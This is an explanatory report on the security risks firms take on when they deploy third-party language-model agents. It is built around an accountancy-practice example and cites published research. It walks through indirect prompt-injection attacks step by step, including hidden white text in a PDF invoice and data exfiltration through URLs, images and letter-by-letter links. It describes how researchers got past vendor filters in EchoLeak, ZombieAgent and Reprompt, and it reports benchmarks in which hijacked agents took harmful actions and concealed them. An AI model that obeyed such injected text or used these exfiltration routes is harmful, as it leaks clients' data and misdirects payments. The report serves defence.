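# Security risks for organisations that deploy third-party AI models, and why they are hard to forecast

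## What does a firm take on when it deploys someone else's AI model?

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) models that another company built and runs on its own computers. The company that builds a model and offers it to others is the *provider*, and an organisation that uses the model in its own work or products is the *deploying firm*. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to whatever text they receive. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are familiar services built on LLMs.

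The security risk depends heavily on what the firm connects to the model. An LLM that only answers questions can give a wrong answer. If the firm links it to mail, client files and payment software, an attacker who steers its output may be able to obtain a tax return or a payment. Responsibility for preventing this is divided because the firm chooses the connections, the provider builds and updates the model, and outsiders write much of the text it processes. This division also makes the losses hard to forecast, since no single party sees the whole system.

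### The parts of a deployment

A hypothetical accountancy practice with ten staff has set up AI software to handle routine client requests. A client emails to ask whether the practice has paid a certain supplier's invoice.

The software combines the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the practice or its software supplier wrote), a description of the available actions, and the client's email. Together these fill the *context window*, all the text the model reads at one time. The software sends this text over the internet to the provider's application programming interface (API), along with a *key*, a secret string that identifies the customer to serve and bill. The provider runs the model and returns more text.

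The model sometimes returns a finished reply, but often it returns a request, in a fixed format, for one of the available actions, such as searching the client files for the supplier's name. The practice's software runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again, and repeats this process until the model returns a reply to the client. Each available action is a *tool*, and the software that links a tool to a particular system, such as a mailbox or an accounting package, is a *connector*. An LLM that uses tools in this way to choose and carry out steps towards a goal is an *agent*.

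The client files in this example serve as a *retrieval store*, a searchable collection of documents from which the software fetches passages into the context window. *Memory* works similarly. An LLM by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that seems to carry over is text that the surrounding software saved and put back. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of memory: the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a store that lasts across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. The store that lasts across sessions is the attractive one for an attacker, because text saved in March can turn up in the context window in June.

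In each case, the firm's software, not the model, accesses the mailbox or the ledger, using whatever logins and permissions the firm gave it. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on those permissions at least as much as on the model.

The context window also mixes text from sources that the firm trusts to very different degrees. Chu writes that the developer usually has the most authority, followed by the operator (here the practice), the user, and last the environment, meaning web pages, documents, incoming mail and anything else a tool returns. He argues that most agent software inverts this order in practice, because it feeds tool results back into the context window without marking them as less trustworthy. This is a single researcher's reading of the literature, but the accountancy example matches the design he describes, since a stranger's email and the practice's own instructions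 reach the model in the same stream of text.

### Three common forms, and who controls what

Firms deploy third-party models in roughly three ways, which differ a good deal in who controls what. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, has tried to set out this division of control in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026).

When staff use a chat service, the provider runs the model, the application, the safety filters and the storage. The firm controls who has an account, which subscription and settings apply, and what staff paste in. CoSAI therefore makes the customer responsible for usage policy, staff training and data classification. It lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data among the risks of this kind of deployment.

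When a firm deploys someone else's AI model, most of the risk comes from information leaving the firm. Small-business guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) describes a contractor who in early 2025 uploaded names, contact details and health records of people in a government programme to an AI system. This was a notifiable data breach, even though no attack was involved. Some providers may also train on what customers submit, depending on the settings or type of subscription, so a firm that has never checked its settings does not know where its clients' data may end up. When staff use personal accounts, which CoSAI calls "shadow AI", the firm cannot control those settings.

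**A customer-facing chatbot** lets strangers write part of the model's context window. The firm, or the supplier that built the chatbot for it, controls the system prompt, the documents the chatbot can draw on and any database behind it. The model provider controls the model and its built-in filters.

CoSAI works through a case in which an attacker gets past a chatbot's safeguards and extracts personal data from a connected database. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems separate. The chatbot's developer is accountable for the checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The deploying firm is accountable for classifying that data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having an incident plan. A firm that builds its own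 chatbot on a provider's API is both developer and deployer, so it takes on both sets of responsibilities. A firm that buys a chatbot avoids some of that work but relies on an additional company, and a weakness in that company's systems can put the firm at risk too.

**An agent that acts in business systems** gives the firm the most control and exposes it to the most damage. The firm picks the tools, sets the permissions and decides which steps need a person's approval. The provider still controls the model, and often the software that runs the agent. CoSAI grades agents by autonomy from level 0, where the system only supplies information, to level 5, where people review decisions afterwards. As the level rises, CoSAI moves accountability for the agent's behaviour from the user towards the developer and the supplier of the agent platform. At every level, the firm remains accountable for the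 boundaries within which the agent works.

This division is helpful, but real systems don't always fit it neatly. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, yet its matrix for managed services marks the customer's part as "shared" in 11 of 15 cells, which it explains as complementary duties on both sides. For ready-made applications, CoSAI assigns retrieved documents to the application's developer, but elsewhere it gives data governance and classification to the customer. If an assistant fetches a confidential letter from a folder that the firm left open to all staff, both assignments apply, and a small firm would be unwise to assume that only the developer is responsible.

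Microsoft recommends that organisations start with ready-made products such as its own Copilot, because these leave the customer the least to design and secure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, but ready-made products do give the customer fewer parts to misconfigure. This is a weaker reason to choose one if it can search the whole company's mail.

Neither the provider nor the firm can tell why the model produced one step and not another, even though the provider holds the model's internal parameters and the firm holds its own logs. Six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make this point in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC). They warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that tools may act outside the boundary that the firm monitors. Logs are of little help because long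 chains of reasoning produce bulky, repetitive records in which useful information is hard to find.

Hidden behaviour planted during training is an even harder case. Such *backdoors* stay inactive until a trigger appears. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites a result that they are indistinguishable from natural features of the training data unless one makes assumptions about the attack. Most of the detection methods that NIST reviews were developed for image classifiers, so it is uncertain how well they work on large language models. A provider's assurance that its model contains no backdoor therefore has some value but cannot be a guarantee.

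A firm that deploys someone else's model is still accountable for its own security. *Small Business Cybersecurity* (Eliot, Marron and Thorn, 2026), a NIST draft for the smallest firms, states that outsourcing security work does not transfer accountability for protecting systems and data. The draft is referring to security contractors, but renting a model seems no different. Legal liability is a separate question that depends on contracts and courts.

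### Threats, vulnerabilities and three kinds of harm

Security specialists use the everyday words "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" in a narrow sense. NIST's glossary defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, and a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. It defines *risk* as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs.

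For the accountancy practice, a criminal who sends false invoices is a threat. Software that passes a stranger's email to the model as if it were trustworthy is a vulnerability. The risk combines how much the practice would lose if the criminal succeeded with how likely that is. The practice can estimate much of the possible harm by listing what its agent can reach. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on attackers, the model and defences that the practice did not build.

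The harm itself comes in three kinds, which correspond to what Eliot and colleagues call the foundational goals of cybersecurity:

- Loss of *confidentiality* means that someone sees what they should not, as when a client's payroll file reaches a stranger.
- Loss of *integrity* means that data or actions are wrong, for instance a draft payment that carries the thief's account number in place of the supplier's.
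- Loss of *availability* means that a system is out of use when the firm needs it, such as an agent that stops working two days before a tax deadline.

Chu finds that integrity is the main concern at every layer of an agent, because the harm is usually an action the user did not intend. Chu also finds that attacks on availability are rare. These findings are based on 116 papers that Chu coded alone, and they reflect what researchers study, which may differ from what firms suffer. Putting integrity first still seems right for a practice whose agent sits between clients and their money.

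Attackers have three main routes to these harms. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the text arrives in material the model reads for a legitimate task, such as an email or a web page. *Data poisoning* means planting corrupt material in what a model learns from or looks up, including a firm's own retrieval store. A *model-access attack* gains or abuses access to a model, its accounts and keys, or the systems connected to it.

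The routes of attack overlap. A poisoned document in a retrieval store may do its damage by injecting instructions, and an attacker may use those instructions to steal a key. The routes also differ in whom they harm. In what NIST calls model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries to reconstruct how it works, which mainly harms the provider. A deploying firm has more reason to worry about its own keys and logins.

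### The accountancy practice in detail

Eliot and colleagues advise even a one-person business to list its assets, the data each one handles, who has access and how the systems connect. For an agent, the list also needs a note of whose words can get in. The practice's agent reads client email, searches client files and drafts payments, and its full reach looks like this:

| Part | What the agent can do there | Do outsiders' words get in? |
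|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Read every message and attachment; send routine replies that nobody checks first | Yes. Anyone with the address can write to it |
| Client files (the retrieval store) | Search and read the files of all clients; save attachments to them | Yes. Clients, suppliers and banks wrote many of the documents |
| Accounting package | Read ledgers and payee details; create and edit draft payments, which a partner releases at the bank | Yes. Supplier names and invoice references come from outside |
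| Memory | Read earlier notes; write new ones | Yes, at second hand, because the notes summarise mail |
| System prompt | Read only | No. The practice's IT consultant wrote it |
| Provider's API | Send the whole context window with every call | Yes. The text that comes back depends on everything above |

An attacker can reach the agent through the client files as well as the mailbox. The files are easier to overlook because staff think of them as internal. But whenever the agent saves an attachment, it puts a stranger's text in a folder that everyone trusts, and a search may retrieve that text months later during work for another client. Because the search covers all clients, a request about one client's invoice can also pull another client's papers into the context window, and the agent can then send them out in a reply.

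The agent operates at two levels on CoSAI's scale. Payments are at level 2 because a person approves each one. Routine replies are nearer level 4 because nobody checks them unless something goes wrong. An owner who thinks a person approves everything the agent does is overlooking these replies.

The six agencies describe an imaginary procurement agent that resembles this one. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies generally advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the accountancy practice has gone beyond that. Many real firms will be tempted to do the same, since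 the sensitive tasks are often the ones that take up staff time.

The practice does have one real safeguard, which is that the agent cannot release money. How much this protects the practice depends on what the partner sees when approving a payment. The partner sees a payee, an amount, an account number and a reference, but the agent filled in all of them, possibly from an attacker's email. The partner will catch a false account number only by comparing it with a record that the agent could not have changed.

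## How does prompt injection work?

Prompt injection works because the accountancy practice's agent processes its standing instructions and a stranger's email in the same way. A large language model receives its whole context window as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words and pieces of words. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. No part of this procedure treats some tokens as orders and others as material to work on. A sentence phrased as an order in an email therefore influences the prediction much as the system prompt does, and the most likely continuation may be a request to carry out the order.

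*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment system. The developers instruct a model to score CVs against the job's requirements, and their software adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruitment system, because the developers' own software passes the line to the model.

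Developers can label the CV as data, and providers can train models to give the developer's instructions priority. Both measures make an attack harder. But the labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only changes how likely the model is to follow one piece of text over another. An operating system, by contrast, checks file permissions on every request, however the request is worded. An attacker who fails with one wording can try another, and the same wording may work on a later attempt because a model's output varies from run to run.

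The practice can't solve this by telling the model to ignore all instructions in emails. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that LLMs are useful because they follow instructions in the text they receive. A client's email saying "please send me the March invoice" is an instruction from an outsider, and the practice bought the agent to act on such requests. The model has to tell, from the text alone, which requests this client may make and which nobody outside the firm may make.

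### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In *direct* injection, the attacker is the person using the system, so anyone who can type into a chatbot can attempt it. The Economist, quoted in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that the logistics firm DPD turned off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on command.

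In *indirect* injection, the instructions arrive in content such as an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) dates the direct form to September 2022 and the indirect form to 2023. It notes that indirect injection scales well for the attacker, since a single poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. The victim often can't see the instructions, because attackers can write them in white on a white background or use special characters that a model processes but a screen doesn't show. Researchers have also embedded instructions in images and audio.

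The practice's agent is an in-between case. A stranger who emails the shared mailbox is an outsider to the practice, but the agent replies to them much as a chatbot would. An attacker can therefore read the replies and adjust the next attempt.

People often confuse both forms of prompt injection with *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to do what its provider trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a bomb. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the provider that doesn't concern them. Brodt and colleagues treat them as separate steps of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context window and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal, if there is one.

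A prompt injection attack on a deploying firm may well not require the model to do anything it would normally refuse. The accountancy agent routinely searches client files and sends emails, so an attacker who wants a payroll file only has to ask it to find the file and email it to them. A provider's evidence that its model resists jailbreaks is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model resists prompt injection.

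### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after *SQL injection*, one of the best-known attacks on websites. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by building an SQL command that includes whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may then return every customer's record.

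Developers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The database never interprets that value as a command, so the protection works without having to recognise an attack.

According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now considers the comparison dangerous, because security staff who know SQL injection will expect an equivalent fix. Developers can enforce a separation between commands and values in a database, but current LLMs have no point at which to enforce one. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate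 SQL injection.

Brodt and colleagues also reject the analogy, but mainly because of what the attacker gains. SQL injection usually gives access to one database, whereas prompt injection gives access to whatever the application can reach. For the practice, that is the mailbox, the client files and the accounting package.

Willison still says that the two attacks share an underlying problem, which is that software mixes trusted and untrusted text. The sources cited here agree on that cause but disagree about whether a complete fix exists. David C argues that one very likely doesn't, because of how current models work. Researchers have experimented with models that represent instructions and data differently inside the network, and if that approach held up against determined attackers, he would need to revise his conclusion. A small firm can't build such a model, so it has to plan for the problem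 to remain.

SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, by which time a great many websites used databases and few had protection. David C also fears a similar wave of breaches now that firms are adding generative AI to most of their applications.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare an LLM to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with less access manipulates into using its access on their behalf. The agent can open the accountancy practice's client files, which a stranger can't. If the stranger's email gets the agent to send out one of those files, the stranger has obtained it without stealing a password.

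Developers can normally fix a confused deputy by making the program check who it is acting for before it uses its access. This check is hard to do with an LLM. When the model asks to search the files, its request depends on the whole context window, and nothing attached to the request identifies the sentence that prompted it. This is why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He advises firms to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit the tools with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

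One proposed rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a practice's agent followed this rule while handling a client's email, it could search only that client's files, so one client could not obtain another's papers. But the client might ask about a supplier's invoice, which could lead the agent to open a document that the supplier wrote. Applied strictly, the rule would then reduce the agent to the supplier's privileges, which are close to none, and it could no longer answer the client. The rule is sound, but it would prevent the agent from doing some of the work the practice wanted it for.

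### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test of whether an attacker can steal data through an agent. The theft is possible when the agent has access to private data, processes untrusted content, and can send information out. The practice's agent meets all three conditions because it can open client files, reads incoming mail, and sends replies. If the practice removes any one of these abilities, an attacker can no longer steal data this way, even if the model follows every injected instruction.

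Willison considers the ability to send information out the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. People also overlook it most often, because a tool can send information even when that isn't its obvious purpose. He lists making requests to other websites, loading an image, and displaying a link for the user to click as examples.

The test covers only theft of information. An attacker who wants to put a false account number into a draft payment doesn't need to get any information out. The attack needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has permission to edit the payment. A firm that has protected its clients' secrets by closing every outgoing channel may therefore still pay the attacker.

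### One supplier document in the accountancy practice

A fraudster posing as a supplier could use the practice's agent as follows:

1. The fraudster emails a PDF invoice. It looks normal, but it contains a few lines of white text on a white background, written for an AI system.
2. The agent saves the attachment in the client's folder, and nothing else happens.
3. Six weeks later the client asks whether the practice has paid this supplier. The agent searches the client files, and the practice's software puts the text of the PDF into the context window, including the hidden lines.
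4. The hidden lines ask for payroll details of other clients. The model returns a search request, and the software runs it, because the agent may search all clients' files.
5. The hidden lines also ask for a reply containing the results, with a copy to an outside address. The practice lets routine replies go out unchecked, so the payroll details leave with the answer about the invoice.

The attack fails if the model ignores the hidden lines at step 4 or 5, which may happen often. If it succeeds, the practice's log contains two searches and an email, and the agent had permission for all three.

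Suppose the partners then make the agent read-only, so it can no longer send mail or edit payments, only search files and write summaries for staff. The payroll details can still leak if the agent requests a web page whose address contains them, because whoever runs a website can see the full address of every page requested from it.

In September 2025 Abi Raghuram demonstrated this against the AI agent in Notion, a workspace product. As Willison recounts, Raghuram hid white text in a PDF and had the agent summarise the file. The hidden text got the agent to read a list of clients and their annual revenue, put this into a web address, and pass the address to its web search tool. The agent thus leaked the client list through a tool that most people would count as read-only.

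Removing web search doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A summary can include an image whose address contains the stolen data, and the program that displays the summary may leak the data by fetching the image automatically. In a May 2026 demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, the agent could send messages without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. Those messages could contain outside images, and opening a message leaked data to the attacker. To make an agent read-only, the firm has to check the agent's own tools and every program that handles its output.

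### Four demonstrations against widely used products

In the four cases below, security researchers showed that such attacks work against products from the largest providers. No reliable source ties any of these cases to a criminal attack.

**EchoLeak** was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many organisations connect to their mail and documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs found it. The attacker only had to send one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that nobody had to click a link or open an attachment, though Copilot still had to retrieve the email while answering a user's question.

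Microsoft had several safeguards, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the researchers got past each one. They worded the email so that Microsoft's injection detector let it through. They wrote the outgoing link in a less common format that Microsoft's link filter missed. They then used an image instead of a link, because the browser loads images automatically, and routed the request through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser's security rules allowed. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Any organisation using Microsoft 365 Copilot was potentially exposed, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side, so customers didn't have to do anything.

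**ShadowLeak** was an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that carries out long research tasks and can read a connected mailbox. The security company Radware (2025) sent an email with hidden instructions, and the agent leaked inbox data when it processed the message. The agent ran on OpenAI's computers, so the data never crossed the customer's network and the customer's security software could not detect the leak. Radware mentions ChatGPT's five million paying business users to indicate scale, but fewer were exposed, because the attack only worked on people who had connected a mailbox to Deep Research and used the agent on it.

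OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it found them, with nothing added. This seems to prevent leaks through web addresses completely, because the agent can no longer write stolen data into them.

The **ZombieAgent** attack got around that fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how Radware researcher Zvika Babo wrote an email containing a ready-made set of web addresses, one for each letter and digit, and instructions to open them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. ChatGPT never altered an address, and Babo could read the data from the order of the visits. The attack could steal data from connected services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. In another version, Babo planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that the theft continued in later conversations.

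Radware's announcement of ZombieAgent (2026) describes only the company's own research, but an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), states that data thefts had already occurred. The announcement does quote a Radware executive who says attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot around AI agents, but it offers no evidence for this, and its legal notice lists the remark among the company's forward-looking statements. Anyone who counts AI incidents from such databases should check what happened in each one.

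**Reprompt** affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as though the victim had typed it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first web request, so the researchers had it make each request twice. Their server then sent further instructions based on each answer, even after the user closed the chat. The researchers obtained the user's name, location and details of past conversations. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not affected, but staff who used a personal Copilot account for work could have leaked whatever they had discussed in it. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026.

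| Case | What the user had to do | Reported to the provider | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Use Deep Research on a connected mailbox | 18 June 2025 | By 3 September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Ask ChatGPT for help with email | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 |
| Reprompt | Click one link | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |

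Each flaw may have stayed open for months after its discoverers reported it, and for an unknown time before that. No victims are known, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, because only OpenAI would have had useful records.

Willison observes that vendors almost always fix such flaws by closing the specific route the data took. This is quick and often effective, but the model may still follow injected instructions, and the next researcher looks for another route. In July 2026 Willison described a similar trick against Anthropic's Claude. Ayush Paul had built a website whose links spelled out the user's details one letter at a time, and he obtained a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap. A firm that connects its own choice of tools to a model may open routes that no vendor is monitoring.

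### Attacks in several stages

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all label that hides how much the attacks have changed. Early attacks manipulated a chatbot's reply, whereas one like ZombieAgent can persist and spread. They propose the term "promptware", by analogy with malware, and divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker's text enters the model's context window and overcomes any refusal. The compromised system then explores what it can reach, stores the text somewhere lasting, fetches new instructions from the attacker, spreads the attack to other systems or users, and finally does the harm. They stress that attackers can skip or merge stages.

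They applied this scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. (These add up to 22, though the paper's abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one".) The number of attacks that spread to other agents, applications or users rose from none in 2023 to three in 2024 and eight in 2025 and January 2026. No case had more than five stages. Only two, including Reprompt, made the model keep fetching new instructions from the attacker.

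These cases are good evidence that multi-stage attacks are possible against real products, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The paper describes its cases as "prominent" but gives no rule for choosing them, and most of the sources are researchers' own accounts of attacks they built. Nassi, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote three of the attacks on the list. Researchers have good reason to publish something more elaborate than last year's demonstration, and the products have also gained memory and connectors, so the number of stages would probably have risen even if criminals had done nothing. The list also doesn't come from a systematic search for criminal attacks, so the small number it includes doesn't mean that few have happened.

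Attacks with more stages don't necessarily cause bigger losses. In November 2024, someone using only messages got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000. The attack had only three stages, and it has been described as the first case with real financial impact.

The scheme is more useful for finding weak points in a particular deployment. In the accountancy practice, an attacker's text could stay in the client files for months, and because replies go out unchecked, the attacker could use them both to steal data and to spread the attack. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated a "worm" against AI email assistants, in which each infected assistant copied the malicious instructions into its outgoing mail. If one of the practice's clients also uses an AI assistant to read email, a reply from the practice could infect that assistant too.

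## How often do injections succeed, and which defences help?

The fraudster's invoice works only if the model follows its hidden instructions, so the practice needs to know how often that would happen. Researchers estimate this by planting injected text where an agent will read it and measuring the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under the test conditions. Published rates range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, its tools, the attacker's skill and the number of tries. A rate quoted without those conditions is of little use to a firm. Limits that ordinary software places on an agent's tools have held up best so far, while defences that rely on the model's own judgement have often failed under serious attack.

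### What 464 attackers managed

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, hosted a three-week public competition to hijack AI agents, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

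Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of what the agent would read. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant wrote a marketing email in the same inbox. The participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

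The headline rates count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals the harmful action, so they understate how often agents take that action. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Agents running on the most resistant models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. A payment to a thief is a loss even if the agent reports it, though a firm that finds out quickly has some chance of reversing the payment.

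Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real fraudster would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn. That seems right given how much the attackers knew, but it doesn't account for differences in skill. The 271,588 attempts include those by beginners, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information would presumably beat the average.

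Hijacking attempts succeeded most often, 4.8% of the time, against agents that call tools, like the one at the accountancy practice. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

Successful attacks also carried over between models. The researchers reran 2,679 of them against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, but none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a good enough injection may not need to know which model a firm uses.

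### One model, many rates

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the competition, but its results in other tests were very different. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark that used only "very strong" attacks. Anthropic tested the model in its Chrome extension against an automated attacker, which tried and combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment.

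| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition | 2.5% |
| "Very strong" attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| "Very strong" attacks, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| "Very strong" attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser extension, model alone | 8.0% |
| Browser extension, with Anthropic's improved safeguards | 1.4% |

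All of these can be correct at once. A vendor could quote 0.5% and a critic 63% without either of them misreporting anything.

The setting can matter as much as the attacker. For the later Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successful injections in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the newer Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment, which VentureBeat says safeguards cut to 2.09%. These figures don't show whether the newer model was more vulnerable when coding or faced a better attacker.

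Whether an injection succeeds can depend on how it reaches the model. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked a marked piece of text through 950 agent runs. Injections against a DeepSeek model always succeeded when they came through tool results but never when they came through memory. An organisation that tested such a model only by planting instructions in its memory would conclude that the agent was safe.

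The most detailed comparison so far is *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026). It gave agents 40 realistic computing tasks, such as debugging a program or organising files, and planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in the material the agents would encounter. These instructions asked the agents to do things like copy out passwords or create an administrator account. The study tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them without any defence. In the undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for traces of the attack, such as a changed login file. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs.

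Success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. The lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short, perhaps before the injection could take effect. The lowest rate that reflects resistance is probably 8.4%, which two models share. The two scoring methods also disagree in places. For GPT-5.4, the judge counted 12.6% of runs as compromised, while the automatic checks counted 19.6%. Human review of a sample found that the judge tended to miss compromises, so the real average across models may be somewhat higher than 19.6%.

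These rates come from a bare research set-up in which the model could run any command. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 previously successful combinations of model, task and attack in two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. The products' more structured tools probably explain part of the drop. Chance likely explains another part, since an attack that worked once often fails on a rerun even when nothing has changed. In the competition, attacks also often failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally worked on.

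### Do more capable models resist better?

Across models from different companies, capability has been a poor predictor of how often injections succeed. Dziemian and colleagues compared success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance with 13 models. INFUSE reports a similar correlation (r = −0.28) using a different test of knowledge.

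Stronger models are sometimes more vulnerable to injections. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as something the task required and carried them out alongside the real work. An agent's skill at completing tasks also helps it complete the attacker's, unless its training has taught it to tell them apart. GPT-5 also finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

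That training has improved quickly at the leading companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

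Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the competition, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant on a tracker that Gray Swan has since launched, with a success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks. On the same tracker, the rate is 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both of these models are also recent, so being new doesn't make a model resistant. Dziemian and colleagues had concluded that the model family and its developer's training matter more than raw capability, and the later results fit that view.

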